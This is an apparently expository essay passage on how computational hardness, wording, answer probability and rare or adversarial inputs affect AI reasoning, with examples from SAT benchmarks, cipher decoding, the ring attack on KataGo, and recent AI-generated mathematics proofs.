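Human readers checked a sample of 480 rewritten statements and judged that 20 had changed the task or introduced an error. The researchers removed those 20, but if the sample was typical, about 4% of the unchecked statements have similar faults.

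Wording also affects models' performance when it isn't meant to mislead them. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) tested models on graph colouring, knapsack and travelling-salesman problems, each presented in several forms. According to Sayeedi and colleagues, the models solved the textbook versions far more often than versions set in everyday life. Complexity theory does not explain this effect, because both versions of a problem require the same computation.

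### Tokens and running time

A program can carry out a search that would take a model far too many tokens to write out, so tests without tools are closer to the theorems about chains of thought. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) tested five open-weight models on twelve standard tasks, asking for step-by-step solutions without code. The models were two from Nvidia's Nemotron family, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and Qwen-235B. Each task used lists or strings of 10 to 100 items, with 32 instances at each size.

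For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks by average output length and by worst-case running time, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The five correlations ranged from 0.008 to 0.213.

| Task | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| Find four numbers in a list with a given sum | 1,968 |
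| Subset sum: find any set of numbers in a list with a given sum | 3,508 |
| Sort a list | 5,466 |
| Find the four numbers whose sum is closest to a target that none reaches | 10,926 |
| Knapsack | 12,421 |

Sorting thus took more tokens than subset sum, although sorting needs only about n log n steps and subset sum is NP-hard. The same was true when the researchers accounted for accuracy. With lists of 80 numbers, the larger Nemotron model needed more tokens to get half the sorting tasks right than to get half the subset-sum tasks right.

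The subset-sum instances were probably easy. The numbers in the paper's example are all below 100. If that is typical, a list of 100 numbers has a total below 10,000 but about 10³⁰ subsets, so on average more than 10²⁶ subsets share each possible sum. A model can therefore add numbers until it is close to the target and then swap a few to reach it. Hard instances of this size would need numbers of about 30 digits, so that only one or a few subsets had the right sum.

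The two tasks with four numbers show a similar effect. Both have a worst-case bound of n³, yet one took more than five times as many tokens as the other. A list of 100 numbers contains about 3.9 million groups of four, and if the numbers are below 200, thousands of those groups can have the same sum. A model can stop once it finds a group that adds up to the target. If no group does, the model has to find the closest one and has no quick way to confirm that nothing is closer.

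Knapsack is also NP-hard, and it took the most tokens of the twelve tasks. The study ranked knapsack by the running time of the table method from the suitcase example, but ranked subset sum as exponential even though a similar table solves it. Ranking both as exponential would have raised the correlations somewhat.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that worst-case complexity describes how running time grows with input size, while the study averaged token use over all sizes from 10 to 100. At these sizes, a method with many small steps can easily take more tokens than one with few, even if its running time grows more slowly. Testing whether token use follows running time would require comparing how token use grows within each task, on instances built to be hard. The low correlations do show that a task's worst-case class is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on it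 at ordinary sizes.

Wu and colleagues propose a measure based on a model's accuracy at token budgets from 1,000 to 16,000. They cut off the model's reasoning at each budget and ask for an answer. The measure is zero if all the answers are right and one if they are all wrong. If accuracy jumped from zero to 100% at 4,000 tokens, the measure would be about 0.5, because 4,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 16,000 on a logarithmic scale.

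Different models ranked the tasks similarly by this measure, with an average correlation of 0.834. The length of the correct answer predicted the ranking better than worst-case time did. Across four of the models, the average correlation was 0.602 for answer length and 0.278 for worst-case time. A model sorting 100 numbers can skip or repeat any of them, while a subset sum answer of four numbers can be checked with three additions. These results suggest that difficulty depends more on the length of the work than on the complexity class, and the choice of instances explains why subset sum was so easy.

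### Formulas with ten variables

Changing the number of clauses per variable in random 3-SAT changes the difficulty of instances without changing the problem, and solvers are slowest near the threshold of 4.267. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues followed their 2024 paper with *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), which tested five newer models, all of which have since been overtaken. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did not use long reasoning in the tests. The fifth, DeepSeek R1, is a reasoning model trained from V3.

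The main version of the test presented each formula as a problem about ordering food. Each diner named up to three foods they liked or disliked, and the model had to choose which foods to order so that every diner had at least one preference met, or report that no choice would work. The formulas had at most ten variables and 110 clauses.

The four ordinary models did well when there were few clauses and when there were very many, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region around the threshold. R1 also did worse there, but it was still more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy regions.

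The pattern resembles a solver's running time, but the cause must be different, because ten variables have only 1,024 assignments and a computer can try them all almost instantly. A better explanation is that guessing works when there are either few clauses or many. With 20 clauses, about 71 of the 1,024 assignments satisfy an average formula, and a model that starts from a sensible choice may need only small corrections. With 43 clauses, the average is about three. With 100 clauses, nearly every formula is unsatisfiable, and a model can be right by answering that no menu will work whenever the list of diners is long.

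Hazra and colleagues similarly argue that the ordinary models relied on statistical cues, which are of little use near the threshold. As evidence, they found that these models did better on formulas with more satisfying assignments, even within the hard region. An accuracy of 10% is also worse than always answering "no solution", which would be right half the time at the point where half the formulas are unsatisfiable.

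R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of satisfying assignments. Its reasoning often resembled MiniSAT's search, including backtracking after contradictions. The researchers conclude that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying method, and suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the difference between R1 and V3. The written traces are only examples, so the steady accuracy is stronger evidence.

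R1's mistakes were mostly slips in a long procedure. In one case it left out one of 48 clauses, and in another it went back to an earlier choice but kept a value it should have erased. It also sometimes answered that there was no solution before it had tried every branch. Its search was less orderly when the formula was written as a menu than when it was written as a list of clauses, which suggests that familiar notation helped.

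Tests on easier problems help show whether models fail by class or by instance. 2-SAT also has a threshold, at one clause per variable, and the ordinary models' accuracy dipped there even though 2-SAT is in P. This favours failure by instance. R1 was almost perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn-SAT, another restricted version that fast methods solve, but not on 3-SAT. That result alone suggests failure by class, but the length of the work explains it without reference to how the problem grows. At ten variables, a model can work through 2-SAT by following chains of forced values, whereas 3-SAT near the threshold makes it branch and retrace its steps.

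### Likely and unlikely answers

None of these experiments fully separates unfamiliarity from the amount of work, but a simple cipher comes closer. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13 "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding takes one easy step per letter, whatever the text means, and a program of a few lines can do it without mistakes.

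In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. They had predicted this difference because a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct output is text to which it already assigns a high probability.

The prediction follows from ordinary probability. Suppose a model decodes a message imperfectly and narrows it to two candidate sentences. The evidence from the letters favours the rarer sentence by 10 to 1, but the other sentence is 1,000 times as common in the training data. The combined odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the common sentence. Choosing the common sentence lowers the expected loss on messages drawn at random from ordinary text, but it gives the wrong answer when a tester has deliberately encoded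 the rare one.

Writing out the steps reduces the uncertainty about each letter, but it did not remove the effect of the answer's probability. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 decode shifted text letter by letter. Its accuracy still varied from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Accuracy also fell when the size of the shift implied more work.

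OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was much better at the task but had the same weakness. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), a follow-up by McCoy and colleagues, reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and that it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. These figures are two years old and are weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers. But they show that a model can fail because an answer is rare, on a task that is easy in the worst case and takes the same number of steps for every message of a given length.

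## Errors on rare, new and hostile inputs

GPT-4's failures on improbable sentences would hardly have lowered its average score on ordinary text, where such sentences are rare. A low average error doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong or whether anyone can find them. Two theorems, both correct, seem to conflict on how much this matters. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes.

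### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every string, and they count any difference from the correct answer as a hallucination. Given a list of models h₀, h₁, h₂, …, they list all possible inputs s₀, s₁, s₂, … and choose the correct answers one at a time so that every model is wrong on some inputs. The answer to s₀ is any string that h₀ does not give. The answer to s₁ differs from those of h₀ and h₁, the answer to s₂ from those of h₀, h₁ and h₂, and so on. Model h₅, for example, is wrong on s₅ and on every later input. The list can include every stage of a model's training, so training on more data does not eliminate the errors.

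Suzuki and colleagues strengthen this result by constructing a single set of correct answers for which every possible model makes errors. No program can produce those answers, because such a program would itself be a model that never errs.

Both proofs define the correct answers so that they contradict the models, and nothing suggests that the answers to real questions follow such a rule. For real tasks, Xu and colleagues use complexity theory, listing satisfiability and subset sum among the tasks on which every polynomial-time model must hallucinate if P ≠ NP. But this is a worst-case result, so the instances that such a model gets wrong could be extremely rare.

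Suzuki and colleagues measure errors by their probability instead of their number. Their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs and any set of correct answers, but it makes three assumptions about the training data:

- The inputs are independent draws from the distribution that the model will face in use.
- Every recorded answer is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, one also needs an estimate of how often long inputs come up.

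The proof uses a program that stores every training input with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. Under any distribution, inputs above some length are very rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so a large enough sample contains nearly everything that will come up.

Suppose the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and input i comes up with probability 1/2^(i+1), so input 0 accounts for half of all requests, input 1 for a quarter, and so on. After ten million examples, the memorising program has almost certainly seen each of the first 20 inputs. Even if it has seen no others and fails on all of them, those infinitely many inputs together make up only one in 2²⁰ requests, or about one in a million.

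Real text would require far more data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and if all were equally likely, the program would have to see most of them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that without assumptions about language, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with input length. A model that succeeds with less data must be using regularities in language, which its inductive bias allows it to do.

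Suzuki and colleagues argue persuasively that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, including limits on computation, and not the theorem about infinitely many errors. Their reason for ignoring improbable errors is weaker. They draw a comparison with data compression, where engineers accept codes that fail on a huge number of very unlikely messages, but engineers can do this because nobody chooses messages to make the code fail. In the numbered example, a user who needs input 40 will almost certainly get a blank every time, however good the average is. The theorem does not cover this user because it assumes that training and use have the same distribution.

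### A superhuman program with a blind spot

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given position, on boards of any size and under the Japanese rules on repetition, is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. The time-hierarchy theorem then implies that no polynomial-time method is right about every position. Unlike most hardness results, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

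Robson's theorem implies nothing about any single board size, but the standard 19-by-19 board has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate perfect play on it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) reasoned that even the best program must have weaknesses, and they looked for some in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

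KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations explored before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games, so it isn't a model trained on human work. But its training is statistical in the same way, because the network learns from positions in proportion to how often they come up in its own games.

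Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, and it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game and learn little, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones.

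The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

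The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program and got an adversary that used a different method. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the version without the passing rule. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end home computers, it still won 72% of 50 games.

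The adversary loses to amateurs, amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the adversary, so no single rating can rank the three. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose.

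This failure has little to do with the hardness of Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. The defense takes little computation, and KataGo gets it wrong because its training did not prepare it for such rings. A trained system can therefore fail on inputs quite different from those that make a problem hard in the worst case.

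Self-play can also miss a simple rule in an easy game. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A short calculation gives the perfect move, which leaves an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs trained by self-play may learn to beat other players at such games without learning to play perfectly. The rule for Nim depends on parity, which is often hard to learn by gradient training.

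### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it learned a slightly different ring attack and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences as well as later versions of this one. For the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. The table gives the results of adversaries trained against each defended program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work.

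| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five results come from ring attacks. Against the December 2023 version, Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally take one back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but won less often when KataGo searched more.

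The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and a further adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, although finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Versions of KataGo since May 2024 may also be harder to beat.

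However, the rings in successful attacks differed only in details such as their size and the shape of the group inside. A human player would defend against all of them in the same way. KataGo learned to handle each variation it trained on, but it did not reliably handle new ones. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Self-play gives a program little incentive to explore positions that it and its copy both misjudge.

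Image classifiers have a similar history. An attacker needs only one weakness that nobody has covered, and *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which each defence blocks a particular attack and researchers then find another that gets past it.

### Rare requests and hostile ones

KataGo's adversaries forced it into positions that rarely occur in its usual games. A system that gets enough requests can also encounter rare inputs without an adversary. A model with an error rate of one in a million makes about a thousand errors in a billion requests. Even if the requests come from the same distribution as the training data, a billion of them include rare inputs that appeared in neither the training data nor the tests.

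Testing cannot easily rule out such errors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, a tester needs to run about three million random requests with no mistakes. The thousand errors may also affect only a few people. If they all concern one unusual kind of timetable, the same universities will get wrong answers every term, and asking again may not help.

An opponent changes the distribution of inputs. Someone who tries random requests on the same model needs about a million attempts to find an error, and can then use it until somebody fixes it. Training an adversary, as Wang and colleagues did, can be much more efficient than random attempts. The important measure is then the work needed to find an error, which is also how cryptographers judge a code. Finding the ring attack on KataGo took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

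How much this matters depends on the use. Few people would gain from sending a delivery planner an awkward list of addresses, but a system that screens insurance claims faces people who profit from its mistakes.

### Tasks that nobody has managed

People also give models tasks because nobody has managed to do them. A registrar may have failed to find a timetable, or a mathematician may have failed to prove a conjecture. These tasks matter most when asking what complexity theory implies about trained models. People usually defend the models by arguing that the instances people meet are mostly easy. The human record supports this partly because people mostly record what they have solved, so it gives no reason to think that a task people have tried and failed to do is easy.

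The earlier timetabling example shows how strong the effect can be. If the office again solves 5 of its 100 hard requests but now misses 9 of the 900 easy ones, its unsolved pile contains 9 easy cases and 95 hard ones. A model that solves every easy case and no hard ones still scores 99.4% on the solved cases, but only 8.7% on the unsolved pile.

If the office buys the model to deal with its unsolved requests, the model's score on the file is almost irrelevant. The chance that a request is hard rises from 10% to 91% if the office has already failed to solve it.

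How strongly a human failure suggests that a problem is hard for computers depends on how people tried to solve it. Nobody could have solved the airport-traffic formula by hand, because it had over 400,000 variables, but that was no evidence that it was hard for a computer, and Lingeling solved it. If specialists have run the best solvers on a formula for months without solving it, their failure is much stronger evidence. Many tasks also remain undone because nobody has tried them, or because they would take more patient work than anyone would pay for. A model could do those tasks without overcoming any computational hardness.

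### Whether skills carry over

One reply is that models learn skills as well as answers, and that skills can carry over to new instances. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that systems trained by reward can discover new strategies, because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, even if no human has done it. Its examples include Go programs that challenged long-held human strategies.

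This is a good answer to the claim that a trained model can only repeat its data. But the paper's evidence is anecdotal, so it can show that discoveries happen but not how often a system fails on new tasks. The paper also concerns training by reward, so it gives less support to the idea that a model that only imitates human text can make discoveries. KataGo does well on some new inputs and badly on others. It plays far better than any person in countless positions it has never seen, yet it has trouble applying what it learned about one kind of ring to another.

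The reply also doesn't remove computational hardness. A model that has learned to search systematically can search any formula, however unfamiliar, but the search may still take exponential time. A model can therefore fail at a new task because it does not recognise which method to use, or because every known method is too slow.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could collect tasks that people had seriously attempted but not solved when the model's training data ended, choosing only tasks whose answers a program can check. They would fix the list before running the model, count every attempt it made, and compare the results with those on solved tasks of similar size from the same source. If the model did about equally well on both sets, its skills would carry over to the unsolved tasks, and people probably failed at those tasks for some reason other than the lack of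 a feasible method.

If the model did much worse on the unsolved tasks, the researchers could run a conventional solver on them with a long time limit. If the solver finished a task quickly, that would suggest the model struggled because the task was unfamiliar. A task that the solver also failed to finish is more likely to be hard, though the failure would not prove it. This comparison is practical for formulas and timetables. Open conjectures in mathematics have no equivalent solver, and published lists of newly solved problems usually omit the failed attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

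## What search, checking and practice add

Developers train models on records of human work and now have them practise on problems whose answers a program can check. They also let models write and run code, call conventional solvers and try many solutions before giving one. A system built this way can find answers that nobody has recorded, including proofs of open conjectures.

### Many tries and a checker

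NP problems suit this approach because their solutions are quick to check, even when they are hard to find. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects its mistakes.

Suppose each try at an instance produces a correct solution with probability p, independently of the other tries. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

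If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds with probability 99.996%. If a 100-variable formula has only one satisfying assignment, a random guess finds it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 1,000 guesses find it with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. An even chance of finding it would take about 9 × 10²⁹ guesses, or 28 trillion years at a billion guesses a second.

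p varies between instances, so its average can mislead. A model may have an average p of 0.01 because it solves 1% of instances on every try and never solves the others. A thousand tries per instance would then still solve only 1% of them. Unless NP is contained in BPP, for every polynomial-time model and every polynomial number of tries, there are satisfiable formulas on which all the tries will probably fail.

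Practice can raise p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. In reinforcement learning with a checker, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to have solved the problem beforehand, but the model does need to succeed occasionally. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the model will almost certainly never succeed during training, so there will be no successful attempts to reinforce.

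### What a system can guarantee

A solution that passes a sound check is correct, whatever produced it. But the check covers only the conditions that somebody programmed, so a timetable checker that ignores room sizes will accept a class of 200 in a room for 30. A failed search does not prove that no solution exists, since a model can propose a million faulty timetables and still miss a good one.

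To show that a formula has no satisfying assignment, a solver such as MiniSAT has to rule out every possibility. A neural network trained on earlier formulas can suggest which variable to set next and which value to try first, and Gal and colleagues cite several attempts to improve solvers this way. The suggestions affect how long the solver runs, but not whether its answer is right. If a formula has 40 variables and every suggestion is right, the solver reaches a satisfying assignment without undoing anything. If the first suggestion is wrong, the solver may have to search through up to 2³⁹ assignments, about 550 billion, before it corrects the mistake.

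When a formula has no solution, even perfect suggestions may not help. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that refuting the formulas about pigeons and holes takes exponentially many steps in resolution, the form of reasoning that underlies this type of solver, so no order of choices, learned or otherwise, makes these solvers fast on them. A quick refutation needs a different kind of reasoning, such as counting the pigeons and the holes.

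Algorithms with predictions offer a bound on running time as well as a correct answer. They use a prediction that may be wrong, and their designers prove how much a bad prediction can slow the algorithm down. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names, ordinary binary search compares it with the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats, which takes at most 20 comparisons.

Suppose a learned model predicts the name's position. The program looks there first to find out which way to go. It then tries the entries 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away until it reaches or passes the name, and finishes with a binary search between the last two entries it tried. If the prediction is wrong by η places, where η is at least 2, the program needs at most

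2⌈log₂ η⌉ + 1

comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a prediction that is ten places off, that is 9 comparisons. The worst possible prediction costs 41, about twice as many as ordinary binary search.

Running a learned method and a complete solver in turns, one step each, gives a similar guarantee for an NP-hard problem. The pair takes at most about twice as long as the faster of the two. But the guaranteed running time is no better than the solver's, which is exponential in the worst case.

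### Models that prove their answers

In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which give an answer and then have to convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that may ask questions before it accepts or rejects. It has to meet a worst-case requirement that, for every input and every model, it accepts a wrong answer with only a small probability. The trained model has to answer correctly and convince the verifier with high probability on inputs drawn from D, which is an average-case requirement.

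For example, a model may output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the coefficients 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so none can be larger. On unusual inputs the model may fail to produce an answer that the verifier accepts, but users will know when this happens.

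Some true answers have no short proof. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a satisfiability solver to study whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that a, b and c never all share a colour when a² + b² = c². Such a colouring exists for n = 7,824 and fits into less than a kilobyte, at one bit per number. None exists for n = 7,825, and the solver's proof of this took up about 200 terabytes. Proofs that a solution is optimal can also be long, because they must show that no better solution exists.

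A verifier that asks random questions can avoid reading a long proof. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how a prover can convince a fast verifier that a formula has no satisfying assignment:

1. Both sides turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other. Its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying ones, which the prover claims is zero.
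2. The verifier asks for this sum with the first variable left open. The reply is a polynomial in one variable, and its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier replaces the variable with a random number, which gives a new total to check, and repeats the previous step for the next variable.
4. When no variables are left, the verifier calculates the value of the original polynomial at the chosen numbers and compares it with the last total.

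If the first total is false, the prover has to give a false polynomial to pass the first check, and the random number almost certainly makes the next total false too. The error then persists until the last step, where the verifier detects it. The verifier's work grows only polynomially, but nobody knows how to calculate the prover's replies in polynomial time. Users of a self-proving model therefore don't have to trust it, but the model must still do the hard computation.

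### Practice on generated problems

In *NP-Engine*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a language model gains from practising on NP-hard problems. They chose ten tasks, including graph colouring, knapsack, meeting scheduling and the travelling salesman problem. For each task, they wrote a generator that makes instances of a chosen difficulty, a checker that tests whether a solution obeys the rules, and a heuristic that quickly finds good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best one.

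The model earned one point for putting its answer in the required format and lost one otherwise. It lost 1.5 points for an invalid solution. A valid solution earned up to one more point, depending on how it compared with the heuristic's, so a route twice as long as the heuristic's earned half a point. Training began with easier instances, since a model that almost never succeeds gets little useful reward.

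The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 5,000 examples. The table compares the model, before and after training, with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. An invalid solution counts as zero in the quality score, and a score of 100 means the model matched the heuristic.

| Measure | Before | After | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions, all tasks | 29.6% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
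| Quality, all tasks | 14.6 | 46.6 | 76.9 |
| Valid solutions, routing tasks | 3.5% | 98.2% | 74.0% |
| Quality, routing tasks | 1.0 | 28.9 | 65.1 |

Practice mainly taught the model to follow the problem's rules. In a separate experiment on the travelling salesman problem, Li and colleagues left the heuristic's solutions out of the reward. The share of valid routes still rose from 4% to 90%, and the quality score rose from 1.9 to 25.6. When the reward used those solutions, the best version produced a valid route every time but scored only 29.0, so its routes were roughly 3.4 times as long as the heuristic's.

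For comparison, if 50 cities lie at random in a square, a route that visits them in arbitrary order is about 4.5 times as long as the shortest one. If the benchmark's cities are similar, the trained model had learned to list each city once but little about finding short routes. Conventional methods could also solve these problems. For example, the subset-sum tests had at most 20 numbers, so a computer could try all of the roughly one million subsets almost instantly.

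Li and colleagues also tested the model on tasks unlike those it had practised. Its average score on five general tests of logic, mathematics, science and following instructions rose from 50.4 to 53.6. The largest gain was 6.1 points in following instructions, which is plausible after so much practice in obeying stated rules. The gain of 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, amounts to eight more correct answers and could be due to chance.

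Li and colleagues report that training on more kinds of task improves this transfer. The evidence is weak, since the average score was 53.0 after training on three tasks, 52.9 after five, 53.1 after seven and 53.6 after all ten. None of the five tests contained a new NP-hard problem, so they don't show whether the model learned anything about search that would help with one. The researchers trained only one size of model and acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently.

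### Searching for proofs

Mathematics also suits generating and checking, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Finding a proof is much harder. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

Limiting the length of a proof makes it decidable whether a statement has one, because a program can try every text up to that length. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP-complete question, if the time allowed is polynomial in n as well as in the length of the statement. The question is in NP because the proof is a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because the statement "this formula has a satisfying assignment" has a short proof if the formula is satisfiable, and no proof otherwise. Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann in a 1956 letter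 how quickly a machine could answer such questions, years before anyone had defined NP.

Both results concern all statements, so they imply nothing about any particular conjecture. Models have become very good at some research-level mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 43 research-level problems whose authors know the answers. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, declared it saturated in September 2026. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on it, according to the news site QbitAI.

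Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, with a fixed budget. The contrast with FrontierMath fits the expectation that problems people have solved are easier than unsolved ones. However, FrontierMath problems require a definite answer, which a model can sometimes reach without a complete proof, and the model might have solved more of the Erdős problems with a larger budget.

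A problem listed as "open" may also have a solution that the list's editor has missed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, said that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

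### OpenAI's manuscripts

When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not revealed how many other problems it had tried. That figure is available for its release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

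Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. For 42%, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. These shares give the following approximate numbers:

| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | 4,000 | 100% |
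| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% |
| Claimed full solutions | 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

The model's actual success rate could be higher than 9%, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Errors could also make it lower. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which were still more than half of the total in late November.

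A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so for this collection.

A formally verified proof can still differ from the paper it accompanies, as a check of one OpenAI result showed. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI says the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics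 does not add up* reports Hansen's view that the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

A proof for the Yang–Mills existence problem has had a more favourable review. The problem is whether a theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October, and on 10 November five outside physicists said they were satisfied with it. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, addresses the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Generating a proof and checking it can therefore establish that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why.

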